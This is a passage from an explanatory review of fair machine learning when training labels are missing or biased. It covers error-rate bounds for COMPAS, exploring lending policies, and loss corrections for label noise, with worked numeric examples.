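Instead of choosing one explanation, a researcher can ask which conclusions hold across a range of them. Fogliato and colleagues do this for risk scores, where a positive label means reoffending and a false negative is a reoffender whom the tool rated low-risk. They let α stand for the share of a group who reoffended without being caught, and make no assumption about who these people are. If P is the share of the group with a recorded positive label, and R is the share with a recorded positive label and a negative prediction, then

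R / (P + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (R + α) / (P + α)

The lower limit applies if the tool rated all the hidden reoffenders high-risk, and the upper limit if it rated them all low-risk. Such bounds can be wide. In the worked population, suppose B has 25 hidden positives, as in the equal-groups case, and the rule accepts B's strong files. B's true false negative rate could then be anywhere from 5/50 to 30/50. The assumption that flips are unrelated to the file narrows this range to a single value, 0.2.

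Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS data published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2016. ProPublica had reported a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for White defendants. A common reply was that such gaps merely reflect different rearrest rates. To test this explanation, the researchers supposed that 12% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, which makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. For simplicity, they assumed no false arrests and no hidden reoffenders among Black defendants. The gaps became wider than those ProPublica had measured for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high-risk and low-risk ratings.

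Whatever the value of α, at least one of the two gaps in error rates is no smaller than it appeared. White defendants had a measured false negative rate of 0.48 and a false positive rate of 0.23. The true gap in false negative rates is smaller than the measured one only if the tool rated more than 52% of the hidden reoffenders high-risk. The true gap in false positive rates is smaller only if the tool rated fewer than 23% of them high-risk, and these conditions can't both be true.

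Other conclusions were fragile. The chance that COMPAS ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender was about 0.69 for both races, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The true figure for White defendants could be from 0.63 to 0.76 with 5% hidden reoffenders, and from 0.51 to 0.84 with 12%. COMPAS had also passed a test of calibration, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. It could fail that test if 4% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, and would fail if 7% were, whatever their scores.

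Using a second dataset, from Pennsylvania, the researchers built a tool that seemed to overestimate White offenders' risk. Accounting for hidden reoffending could also make this apparent overestimate disappear. In one version of the test, 6.9% of White reoffenders escaping rearrest would be enough.

These are worst cases, and Fogliato and colleagues think it unlikely that hidden reoffenders would all be at one end of the scale. The assumption about which group has the hidden reoffenders matters more. There is good evidence that police miss more White offenders for drug offences, but the 16-state data discussed earlier suggest the opposite for violent crime. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the bounding approach to the full range of achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy when some labels are missing.

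### Whether the trade-off is real

Cooper and Abrams argue that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a modelling choice. Researchers who write the two as competing goals assume from the start that they cannot support each other. The usual phrase "cost of fairness" also implies that fairness is what must be justified, although one could equally speak of the "cost of accuracy". Cooper and Abrams see two further hidden value judgements. One is treating fairness as equal rates, when repairing past disadvantage may require unequal treatment. The other is counting only a decision's immediate errors, when detaining someone before trial, for instance, may make a later arrest more likely.

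Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, reply that the way a conflict is described can't cause it. If groups differ in the population, an accurate model trained on a representative sample will reproduce the difference, and a rule that makes outcomes more similar must add errors. They cite a proof by Menon and Williamson that accuracy and fairness can both reach their maximum only if the outcome is independent of group. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) summarises the proof in the same way. Where a constraint has raised accuracy in a dataset with real group differences, Poe and El Mestari attribute the gain to chance in an unrepresentative sample.

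If the labels are correct, Poe and El Mestari are right about the worked population. The constraint lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, and the 30 defaulters won't repay whatever terms we use. Their argument fails if the groups are equal. They hold that fair machine learning has no purpose when groups don't differ, but here the unconstrained learner rejects everyone in B, and the constraint raises accuracy by 7.5 points. Blum and Stangl's theorem predicts this gain, so it isn't chance. Poe and El Mestari would prefer a more representative sample. That is good advice if it means better labels, not just more of the same records.

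Their general claim also depends on the fairness criterion. They define fairness as similar outcomes for groups, which fits demographic parity. But in the earlier example with 60 qualified applicants in one group and 40 in the other, a perfect classifier satisfied equal opportunity, so that constraint didn't reduce accuracy. Their experiment doesn't establish the general claim either, because it doesn't measure any classifier's accuracy. It measures how far apart the groups' feature values are in three synthetic datasets, before and after software adjusts them. The groups were furthest apart in the one dataset where both had the same share of positives, even though a perfect classifier would satisfy demographic parity there.

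Poe and El Mestari also reject the construct space because nobody can know what is in it. This is too strong, since a quality missing from one dataset may be measurable by other means. In the hospital case, laboratory values showed differences in health that the cost label had hidden. Their other point, that a lender may care about default itself and not some abstract creditworthiness, is sound for such a lender.

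Cooper and Abrams show that a loss measured on biased labels doesn't prove that a trade-off exists, but their argument doesn't rule one out. They suggest using a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible amount of past unfairness, and correcting for that unfairness, though they acknowledge that this introduces value judgements of its own. In the worked population, whether the constraint is expected to improve true accuracy would depend on the prior. Suppose a developer considers only the two explanations in the first table and assigns probability w to the one in which the groups are equal. The expected change in true accuracy from the constraint is then 7.5w − 2.5(1 − w) points, which is positive if w is above 1/4. Both explanations predict the same records, so collecting more data of that kind would not change w.

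## Labels that exist only for people who were accepted

Missing labels are in one respect easier to deal with than wrong ones, because a developer can sometimes obtain them, whereas collecting more similar records doesn't correct wrong labels. If a lender doesn't know whether a certain kind of applicant would repay, it can lend to a few of them and find out. Its decisions therefore affect the data it later learns from.

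Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that such a lender should learn to decide, which means looking for the policy that does best on all applicants, including those whose labels the lender has never seen. The alternative, learning to predict, means fitting a model to the available labels and accepting everyone whose predicted score is high enough.

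### The value of a policy

A policy, π, gives each kind of applicant a probability of acceptance. A loan costs the lender c, a number between 0 and 1, and a repaid loan returns 1. The lender gains 1 − c when a borrower repays, loses c when a borrower defaults and gets nothing from a refusal. Accepting an applicant with score s therefore gains s − c on average, and the utility of a policy is

u(π) = average over all applicants of π × (s − c)

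Refusals count as zero because the lender never learns what a refused applicant would have done. If c = 1/2, utility increases with true accuracy, so the Bayes-optimal classifier maximises utility. A higher c raises the score an applicant needs to be accepted.

Fairness enters as a penalty:

v(π) = u(π) − (λ/2)(b_A − b_B)²

Here b_A and b_B are the two groups' average benefits from the policy, and λ sets how heavily a difference between them is penalised. Kilbertus and colleagues mostly define the benefit as being accepted, so the penalty discourages departures from demographic parity.

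If the lender knew every score, the best policy would be a cut on the score, possibly a different one for each group. In practice it has to estimate scores from past loans, and some earlier policy, π₀, determined which loans exist. The records then follow what the paper calls the induced distribution:

share of records with features x, group g and label y ∝ P(y | x, g) × π₀(x, g) × P(x, g)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The distribution of accepted applicants differs from that of the full population only by the middle factor. Applicants with half the chance of acceptance appear half as often, and the kinds of applicants the old policy always refused don't appear at all. Among people with identical files, those accepted are still representative, as long as the old policy used only the file and the group.

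### Rules that never discover their mistakes

This example reuses the first worked population, but with correct labels and c = 1/2. Group A has 150 strong files and 150 weak ones, and group B has 50 of each. Strong files score 0.8 and weak ones 0.2. A hypothetical past lender accepted only A's strong files. It made 150 loans, and 120 borrowers repaid, for a total utility of 45 units. The total would have been 60 if the lender had also accepted B's strong files.

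The records can't show this, because a rule that accepts B's strong files and a rule that refuses them make the same decisions about the 150 people with labels, and so have the same measured utility.

Proposition 1 in the paper generalises the example. If the best policy would accept some set of people whom the old policy refused, at least one model that maximises the objective on the old policy's data leads to a worse policy than the best one. The proof uses the tie just described. How a policy treats people who are absent from the data doesn't affect its measured value, so a policy that refuses them all can also achieve the maximum.

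The proposition leaves open whether a learner will pick the bad rule, because a model may extrapolate correctly from the people in its training data to everyone else. Kilbertus and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on FICO credit scores, with 80% White and 20% Black applicants. A new bank knows applicants' scores but not how likely each is to repay, and it needs at least 70% of its borrowers to repay (c = 0.7). It starts with a cut-off somewhere between 500 and 800, draws 10,000 applicants, fits a logistic regression to repayment data from those above the cut-off, and then accepts anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%.

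Lenient first cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions. With a first cut-off of 650 or higher, the learned policies were essentially useless, and the researchers chose the large sample to show that this was not due to a shortage of data. The harsh cut-offs led to demographic parity, as does any rule that accepts everyone or no one, so a developer who looked only at the gap in acceptance rates would have preferred the useless policies.

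If the first cut-off is below the best one, it refuses only people whom the best policy would also refuse, so the proposition doesn't apply. The researchers therefore go too far when they argue that lowering the first cut-off is no solution, however low it goes, on the grounds that any fixed cut-off refuses someone. In practice, however, a new lender doesn't know where the best cut-off lies.

Proposition 2 concerns lenders that keep retraining, starting from a rule stricter than the best one. An update is "non-exploring" if it never accepts anyone whom the previous rule refused. If every update is non-exploring, the lender never reaches the best rule. If the update in round t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ, the probability that the lender has missed the best rule is at least 1 minus the sum of the δₜ. Some learning methods change a rule only after it makes errors on the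 training data. If a lender is so cautious that every borrower repays, such a method has no errors to learn from, and the lender stays too cautious indefinitely.

Real lenders see defaults, so their updates need not be non-exploring. The theorem therefore covers only an extreme case, and the evidence for ordinary cases comes from simulations.

### Giving every kind of applicant a chance

An exploring policy gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Suppose the lender in the worked population adopts one. It still accepts all of A's strong files, but now accepts a fifth of B's strong files and a tenth of all weak files too. For simplicity, the numbers below match the true scores exactly.

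| | Applicants | Chance of acceptance | Loans | Repaid | Weight | Weighted repaid | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong file | 150 | 1 | 150 | 120 | 1 | 120 | 30 |
| A, weak file | 150 | 0.1 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| B, strong file | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| B, weak file | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Inverse propensity weighting gives each borrower a weight of 1 divided by their chance of acceptance. Each of the ten borrowers from B with a strong file counts as five applicants. In the raw records 73% of borrowers repaid, but weighting lowers the repayment rate to 50%, the true base rate.

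The lender can now evaluate policies it has never used. Accepting the strong files in both groups would bring 160 repaid loans and 40 defaults, for a utility of 60 units, or 0.15 per applicant. The weighted records also give that rule's true positive rate, which is 120/150 in A and 40/50 in B. In general,

u(π) = (1/N) × sum over past loans of (π / π₀) × (y − c)

where N is the number of applicants. The paper writes this as an average over the induced distribution, which contains only accepted people, but dividing by the number of loans would give the wrong answer. It would inflate the two groups' benefits by different factors here, because the lender accepted 55% of A and 15% of B.

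Proposition 4 states that a search among exploring policies, using data from any exploring policy, can come as close as desired to the best possible value of v. The best policy may be a fixed cut, which doesn't explore, but a policy that accepts everyone above the cut, and everyone else with probability 1/n, approaches it as n grows. Accepting every hundredth applicant who would otherwise be refused would also work, without any random decisions.

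The guarantee assumes plenty of data. If the lender had accepted only one of B's 50 strong files, that borrower would have a weight of 50, and a single default would make all 50 look like defaulters. Kilbertus and colleagues reduce this problem by updating the policy in rounds, so that the kinds of applicant who repay soon become more likely to be accepted.

Weighting corrects for who was accepted, but not for errors in the labels. Suppose an employer uses weighting to decide whom to hire, and a prejudiced manager records half of B's good workers as bad. Four of the ten people hired from B with strong files then have a positive label. The weighted estimate is 20 out of 50, and the employer wrongly concludes that it should stop hiring people from B with strong files.

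The experiments compared fixed cuts, retrained each round, with two kinds of exploring policy. In a "logistic" policy, the chance of acceptance rises smoothly with the applicant's features. A "semi-logistic" policy accepts everyone the model rates as worth accepting and gives the rest a smaller chance. In one artificial population, the chance of a positive label rose steadily with a single feature. The exploring policies found the best cut, while the fixed cuts got stuck because the model had no data from below them. In a second population, people worth accepting fell into two separate ranges of the feature. The fixed cuts found only the upper range, while the exploring policies found the best single cut.

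The researchers also simulated release decisions with the COMPAS data. The fixed cuts did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies overtook them and came closer to demographic parity, even without a fairness penalty. Counting all gains and losses from the start, the exploring policies were ahead after about 100 rounds. Each round had 4,096 decisions, so this took roughly 400,000 decisions, with the same people drawn many times. A county court would take far longer than the simulation to make that many. The simulation also treats the recorded rearrests as the true outcomes, although the researchers acknowledge that the dataset probably suffers from selective labels.

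### Whether prediction and decision can be separated

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues instead that a preference for fairness should change only how a decision-maker uses predictions, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups, and not how a developer estimates them. In its college admissions example, including race as a feature could make admissions both fairer and more efficient.

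Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, develop the argument formally. A planner can admit a fixed share of a population and wants to maximise

sum over admitted people of (weight of the person's group) × (expected true outcome)

A planner who cares about equity gives the disadvantaged group a higher weight. The best policy ranks people within each group by expected outcome and gives each group its own cutoff. If group B's weight is 1.25 times group A's and A's cutoff is 0.5, then B's cutoff is 0.4. The weights affect only the cutoffs, so the planner wants the same predictions whatever her views on equity. Rambachan and colleagues call this "equity irrelevance".

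The result holds even when the recorded outcome is a biased measure of the true one. With enough data, the planner can predict the recorded outcome as accurately as possible, then use her beliefs about the errors to convert this into a prediction of the true outcome. In the example population with mislabelled positives, a planner who believes that ν = 0.5 would double B's observed scores from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. The data are useless only if she believes that the recorded outcome gives no information about the true one.

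This approach has an advantage over the constrained problem because it expresses the belief about label errors and the preference for equity as two separate numbers that others can dispute, whereas a fairness constraint mixes them together. But the belief is no easier to check, since biased records fit many flip rates equally well.

Rambachan and colleagues rely on a weak assumption, that the planner's training records are a random sample of the whole population. Their examples don't fit it, because performance reviews of current employees and repayment histories of current borrowers cover only people whom someone chose. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that prediction and decision are hard to separate once decisions determine which labels exist. Fitting the past lender's 150 loans more accurately would not have revealed B's strong files.

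The reply doesn't refute all of the economists' case. With the exploring policy's records, the lender doesn't need a special training method. In those records, 80% of B's borrowers with strong files repaid, which is their true score, and a planner could apply whatever cutoffs she likes to such estimates. Weights still matter if the model is too simple to fit each kind of file separately, because it will then fit best where the loans are most numerous. But the lender must change how it decides whom to accept, taking into account what an acceptance would reveal. Equity then becomes relevant to the predictor, because a planner who lowers B's cutoff gets more labels from B, which improves her later predictions about B.

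### Optimising outcomes and preferences together

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) also starts from outcomes instead of the properties of predictions. Its example is a public defender's office that can pay for some clients' rides to court. Missing a hearing can lead to arrest and jail. The clients most likely to miss court are not necessarily those for whom a ride would make a difference, so predicting risk accurately isn't enough to allocate the rides well.

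The obvious policy is to give rides to the clients for whom each dollar most increases the chance of attending court. This favours people who live near the courthouse, since their rides are cheap. In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live further away than White clients. The researchers used 22,283 cases and assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and always get the client to court. They estimated that, with a budget of about $80,000, average spending under this policy would be $7.40 per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

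To address this, the decision-maker states how much a difference in spending matters, and the method maximises

average value of outcomes − sum over groups of λ × |average spending on the group − average spending overall|

within the budget. Because the penalty is an absolute value, the whole problem becomes a linear program, with the probability of each action for each kind of client as the unknowns. Ordinary software solved random cases with 1,000 kinds of client, ten groups and five possible actions in one to two seconds. For arbitrary preferences, the problem can be too hard to solve efficiently.

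For an artificial population with two groups of equal size, the researchers plotted the maximum number of court appearances achievable under each division of the rides between the groups. Equal spending, equal false negative rates and the most appearances overall each correspond to one point on that curve, and their hypothetical policymaker prefers a different point. Fixing a fairness rule in advance amounts to choosing a point without asking anyone which trade-off they prefer.

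The researchers asked 136 people, from a sample matched to the US population, how to divide rides between Black and White residents if rides for Black residents cost more. The vast majority were willing to give up some court appearances to provide more rides to Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave each group about half the rides, but views varied widely within both parties. This supports the claim that no single criterion fits everyone's preferences, but it doesn't settle whose preferences should set λ.

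A court sees whether a client attends with a ride or without one, but never both for the same client. The office therefore has to give rides to learn their effect, just as a lender has to make loans to learn who repays. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prove limits on the size of trial needed. Adding the parity term does not change these limits, because spending on each group depends only on who gets rides. This reasoning would not apply to a preference for equal true positive rates, which depend on the outcomes themselves. In simulations, trials that adapted to early results served participants better than fixed randomised trials and often found a good policy sooner.

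### Fairness measured on accepted people

Selective labels distort fairness measurements as well as predictions. For example, equal opportunity compares true positive rates between groups, but among accepted people this rate is 100% in both groups by definition. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap is therefore always zero, whatever happened to the people who were refused. These data give an algorithm no signal for reducing the gap.

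A common remedy is to predict the missing labels and compute the gap from observed and predicted labels together, but this can also hide unfairness. Suppose a lender in the worked population accepts all of A's strong files but only 20 of B's 50 strong files. The lender correctly predicts that 30 of A's 150 refused applicants would have repaid. In B, 34 of the 80 refused applicants would have repaid, but the lender predicts only 4.

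| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 150 | 50 |
| True positives accepted | 120 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Same rate, accepted people only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Positives, with predictions filled in | 150 | 20 |
| Same rate, with predictions filled in | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The true gap is 48 points, but the measured gap is zero because the lender's low opinion of the applicants it refused makes the refusals look justified.

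Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for this error. For each group, let r be the share refused, e the predicted minus the actual share of positives among those refused, and q the share of the whole group counted as positive after filling in. Then

measured true positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − r × e / q)

For group B, r is 0.8, e is −0.375 and q is 0.2, so the factor is 2.5 and the true rate of 0.32 appears as 0.80. The measured difference between the groups' base rates equals the true difference plus the difference between the groups' values of r × e.

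A decision-maker can reduce the error by predicting better for refused people, or by refusing fewer people in the group where predictions are poor. The SELLF algorithm does both. It penalises the measured gap and discourages policies under which accepted and refused people look very different, because predictions about refused people are least reliable under those policies.

They tested it in a simulated lending market, where a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Each method started with resources of 1,000 and was meant to keep the gap in true positive rates below 0.05.

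| Method | True gap | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods that see accepted people's labels | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness method that sees everyone's labels | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone with under a 25% chance of acceptance | 0.05 | 1,326 |

The three ordinary fairness methods behaved much like the profit-maximiser, as expected from the argument about accepted people. SELLF nearly closed the gap, but its profit was about 60% lower. Much of that loss seems to come from enforcing equal opportunity in this market rather than from missing labels, since the method with full information earned even less.

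Results were weaker in the other two simulations. In a simulation of admissions to a Brazilian exam-preparation programme, the aim was for equal shares of both groups to be able to pass. No method got the gap below 0.05, and SELLF and the method with full information both reached a gap of 0.12. In a simulation of bail decisions, SELLF averaged a gap of 0.05 in accuracy, but no method made a profit, so releasing nobody would have been at least as profitable. All three simulations use real data only as a starting point and assume simple rules for how people change.

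### Learning from accepted people alone

Exploration may be unnecessary if past decisions were varied enough. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) gives two conditions. Every kind of applicant must have had some chance of acceptance, and people with the same file must be equally likely to have a positive label whether they were accepted or refused. If both hold, a model trained on accepted people also applies to refused people, and a developer can use its predictions in place of the missing labels.

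The second condition often fails when people make the decisions. Suppose a loan officer meets B's 50 applicants with strong files and accepts the 20 who make the best impression. Suppose also that 19 of those 20 repay, which gives an estimated score of 0.95, but only 21 of the other 30 (70%) would have repaid. No weighting based on the file can correct this, but accepting some applicants at random can, because the lender then sets each applicant's chance of being accepted.

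Coston and colleagues also reverse the problem of maximising accuracy at a fixed level of fairness. They fix an acceptable loss of accuracy and look for the model with the smallest gap between groups. This suits a bank that wants a fairer credit model that performs about as well as its current one, or a regulator who asks whether such a model exists.

The researchers applied the method to 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of the applications and received 19.7% of the funded loans. When the researchers filled in the missing labels, their method found models with smaller gaps in predicted risk between regions and about the same performance. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the gaps for every method, and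 it overstated the performance of models trained only on funded loans.

Nobody knows how refused applicants would have behaved, so the researchers generated both the funding decisions and the defaults from models of the real data. This meant that both conditions held by construction. The experiment shows how misleading a test on funded loans can be, but not how well the method works when a loan officer's private impressions influence decisions.

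A second application tested whether COMPAS produces larger racial gaps than it needs to. The average COMPAS prediction was 0.194 higher for Black than for White defendants. Among simple models that predicted rearrest about as well, the difference ranged from −0.060 to 0.120. A court could therefore have used a model with a smaller gap and almost the same measured accuracy. However, the audit measures accuracy against rearrests and leaves out people who stayed in jail.

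When past decisions followed a strict cut-off, some kinds of applicant had no chance of being accepted, so Coston and colleagues' first condition fails. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) addresses this case for models that change the population they predict, as when a refused loan affects someone's credit score. If the population reacts mildly enough to the model, a developer who sees every label and keeps retraining will reach a stable model, one that best fits the population it creates.

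With labels only for accepted people, retraining can end as far from that model as the allowed models permit, even if the population doesn't react. In the proof's example, everyone has a positive label, but the model has a single parameter, so raising the score of one kind of person lowers the score of the other. A model that slightly favours the rarer kind accepts only them. Because they all succeed, retraining moves the model to the most extreme setting allowed, and the other 90% of the population are still refused. The example shows only that this can happen, since a more flexible model could avoid it.

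Their remedy sets upper and lower limits on each refused person's probability of a positive label, then trains the model for the worst case within those limits. To set them, the method assumes that similar people have similar probabilities. If applicants just above the cut-off repay 60% of the time, those just below it should repay at a similar rate. In a simulated lending market with a penalty for unequal acceptance rates, the gap between the limits narrowed to about 0.08 over 400 rounds, and the method performed almost as well as one that saw every label.

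The main experiment assumes that the developer knows how quickly probabilities can change from one applicant to the next. Results were similar when the assumed rate was off by up to 50%. But Valdrighi and colleagues note that a developer can't learn this rate only from people above a cut-off, and in a further experiment they estimate it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. The method is meant to avoid exploration, but it may still need a small amount to estimate the rate.

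### The cost and ethics of exploring

In the worked population, the exploring policy has a utility of 42 units, compared with 45 for the old policy, because the lender loses 6 units on weak files and gains only 3 on B's strong ones. If another 400 applicants arrive, the lender can use what it has learned to get 60 units instead of 45, which more than makes up for the 3 units lost by exploring.

Test lending is less worthwhile when few similar applicants will follow. Suppose c = 0.7 and the lender thinks the repayment rate for a certain kind of applicant is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. Ten test loans lose 1 unit on average and nearly always show which rate is correct. If it is 90%, each later loan gains 0.2 on average, and if it is 30%, the lender stops lending to such applicants. The expected gain is therefore about 0.1 per later applicant, so the test pays off only if the lender expects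 at least about ten more. A profit-seeking lender therefore has less reason to learn about small groups.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best strategy for a single kind of applicant. If the lender values future profits less than present ones, it should accept everyone at first and stop for good once the estimated success rate falls below a limit, which starts low and rises towards c as evidence accumulates. This strategy needs no randomness, but an unlucky run of defaults can permanently shut out people who would have repaid. If the lender instead cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of acceptance. Kilbertus and colleagues' objective ignores losses made while learning, which helps to explain why it favours permanent exploration.

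Applicants can also suffer. In the worked example, 16 of the 20 borrowers with weak files default, which may damage their credit records. A lottery accepts ten of the 50 people in B with strong files and refuses the other 40, whose files are identical. That may seem arbitrary, but the old policy refused all 50.

Exploration never requires extra refusals, because refusing someone doesn't reveal whether they would have succeeded. The semi-logistic policy therefore accepts everyone predicted to succeed. Kilbertus and colleagues think it suits lending, where refusing such people would seem wasteful to the bank and objectionable to the applicant. They reject full randomisation as unethical because it would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip, and they leave open how much courts should randomise, if at all.

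The main objection in criminal justice is that extra releases put third parties at risk without their consent. A court could limit the risk by exploring only with defendants just above the risk level at which it normally detains people. The lending simulation offers some support for this approach, since the version of SELLF that refused the least promising applicants outright still kept the gap at 0.05. The court would learn where its cut-off should be, but nothing directly about the defendants it considers most dangerous.

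## Correcting the training loss for biased labels

Accepting more applicants supplies missing labels but does not correct wrong ones. A developer who can't get better labels can still change the loss, which is the penalty that training gives each prediction. Training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss, called the risk. If the loss is 1 when a prediction differs from the observed label and 0 when it matches, the classifier with the lowest risk also has the highest observed accuracy. Several methods keep the records as they are but change these penalties. Developers can't learn the flip rates from the biased data, so each method needs an assumption from outside that data.

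### A loss that is right on average

Wang and colleagues, whose examples of harm appeared earlier, also propose a repair for a developer who knows the flip rates in each group. It replaces the loss ℓ with a corrected loss ℓ̃:

ℓ̃(h, recorded positive) = [(1 − ν⁻) ℓ(h, 1) − ν⁺ ℓ(h, 0)] / (1 − ν⁺ − ν⁻)

ℓ̃(h, recorded negative) = [(1 − ν⁺) ℓ(h, 0) − ν⁻ ℓ(h, 1)] / (1 − ν⁺ − ν⁻)

Here ℓ(h, 1) is the ordinary loss when the true label is positive, and ℓ(h, 0) is the loss when it is negative. The formula comes from Natarajan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues apply it with separate error rates for each group. They assume that errors depend only on the true label and the group, and that each group's two error rates sum to less than 1.

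To see why it works, take a true positive. The record is positive with probability 1 − ν⁺ and negative with probability ν⁺, so the average corrected loss is

(1 − ν⁺) ℓ̃(h, recorded positive) + ν⁺ ℓ̃(h, recorded negative)

The terms in ℓ(h, 0) cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(h, 1) add up to [(1 − ν⁺)(1 − ν⁻) − ν⁺ν⁻] / (1 − ν⁺ − ν⁻), which equals 1. This leaves ℓ(h, 1), the loss on the true label. The same calculation for a true negative gives ℓ(h, 0).

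In the first worked population, half of B's positives have negative labels and there are no other errors, so ν⁺ = 0.5 and ν⁻ = 0. The corrected costs for B are:

| | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positive | −1 | 2 |
| Recorded negative | 1 | 0 |

The negative loss offsets the loss from accepting people who would repay but have negative labels. On average, there is one such person for every recorded positive. Of B's 50 people with strong files, 20 have positive labels and 30 have negative ones. Accepting them all gives a loss of 30 − 20 = 10, and rejecting them all gives 2 × 20 = 40. These are the true numbers of errors, because 10 of the 50 would default and 40 would repay. For the weak files, accepting gives a loss of 40 and rejecting gives 10, which are also the true numbers of errors. The learner therefore finds the Bayes-optimal classifier without any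 fairness constraint.

If the developer assumes a flip rate of ν̂ when the real rate is ν, the learner accepts people in B with a true score of at least (1 − ν̂) / (2(1 − ν)). This cutoff is too high when the assumed rate is too low, and vice versa. In the worked population, any assumed rate between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the right decisions if the groups are equal. But if the labels are correct, every assumed rate above 0.2 makes the learner accept 50 people, 30 of whom will default.

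High flip rates also make the corrected loss unstable. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped 55% of men's positive labels and 35% of their negative labels. The denominator is then 0.1, so accepting a recorded positive gives a loss of −5.5 and rejecting one gives a loss of 6.5. The loss is still correct on average, but a handful of unusual records can change it substantially.

### Correcting the constraint

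A developer who also wants equal opportunity or equalized odds needs to correct the constraint. Wang and colleagues correct it by estimating the true positive rate as (1 − ν⁺) times the observed true positive rate plus ν⁺ times the observed false positive rate. This estimate relies on the mistaken lemma discussed earlier, that acceptance is unrelated to the true label once the observed label is known.

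The noise model leads to a different formula. Within a group, some of the people who are both accepted and recorded as positive are true positives, and the rest are mislabelled negatives:

share accepted and recorded positive = (1 − ν⁺) × share accepted and truly positive + ν⁻ × share accepted and truly negative

The two shares on the right add up to the acceptance rate, so the equation has one unknown. Solving it, and doing the same for the group's base rate, gives

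TPR = (share accepted and recorded positive − ν⁻ × share accepted) / (share recorded positive − ν⁻)

FPR = (share accepted and recorded negative − ν⁺ × share accepted) / (share recorded negative − ν⁺)

The true positive rate needs a correction only for negatives recorded as positive. If there are none, as in Blum and Stangl's model, the formula reduces to the observed rate. The denominators don't depend on the classifier, so software that handles the original constraint can also handle the corrected one.

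The earlier example with errors in both directions shows the difference. There, 30% of B's positives and 30% of its negatives had the wrong label. The Bayes-optimal classifier accepted 50 of B's 100 people, 31 of whom were among the 50 recorded positives.

| | True positive rate in B | Apparent gap from A |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.62 | 18 points |
| Published correction | 0.55 | 25 points |
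| Correction from the noise model | (0.31 − 0.15) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.80 | 0 |

The published correction makes the apparent gap larger instead of removing it.

The right formula is sensitive to the assumed rate when true positives are rare. Suppose B's base rate were 10%, with the 30% errors and the true and false positive rates unchanged. Assuming a ν⁻ of 0.28 would give a true positive rate of 0.62 instead of 0.80, and assuming 0.32 would give 1.34, which is impossible.

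### The group-weighted peer loss

Wang and colleagues' second method needs only the sum of the two flip rates in each group. It builds on the peer loss, which compares a prediction with the person's own label and subtracts the loss from a random pairing:

peer loss = ℓ(prediction for person i, label of person i) − α × ℓ(prediction for person j, label of person k)

The method draws j and k at random from the same group as i. This paragraph assumes α = 1. A classifier that ignores the features matches people's own labels no better than labels drawn at random from their group, so its average peer loss is zero. Label errors shrink every classifier's average peer loss in a group by the same factor, 1 − ν⁺ − ν⁻, so dividing by that factor in each group undoes the shrinkage. If half of each group is truly positive, the corrected average equals the true error rate minus 1/2.

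In the example population, a rule that accepts only B's strong files disagrees with 35% of B's own labels and 50% of randomly paired ones. The difference is −0.15, and dividing it by 0.5 gives −0.30. This matches the true error rate in B, 0.20, which is 0.30 below one half.

The learner's decisions depend heavily on the assumption about base rates. With α = 1 and a separate rule for each group, the learner accepts everyone whose observed score is above the group's recorded share of positives, whatever the flip rates are. B's recorded share is 25%, so the learner accepts B's strong files, which score 0.4, and rejects the weak ones, which score 0.1. It would do so even if every label were correct and most of the borrowers with strong files were going to default. Knowing the flip rates affects only how much weight each group gets when the groups share a model.

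Other base rates require a different α, which depends on the true base rate. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that 0.3 worked best on the census income data. Their corrected constraints for this method also rely on the mistaken lemma. When half of the true labels and half of the observed labels are positive, the published formula multiplies by 1 − ν⁺ − ν⁻, but under the noise model it should divide by that factor.

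### Results with known and estimated flip rates

The experiments added errors to the training labels at a different rate for each group and kept the original labels for testing. Every classifier had an equalized-odds constraint. In the table, the first number in each cell is the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates, in percentage points. The second is accuracy in per cent.

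| Training | Census income | COMPAS arrests, four groups | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.5 / 83.8 | 5.9 / 66.0 | 0.7 / 74.5 |
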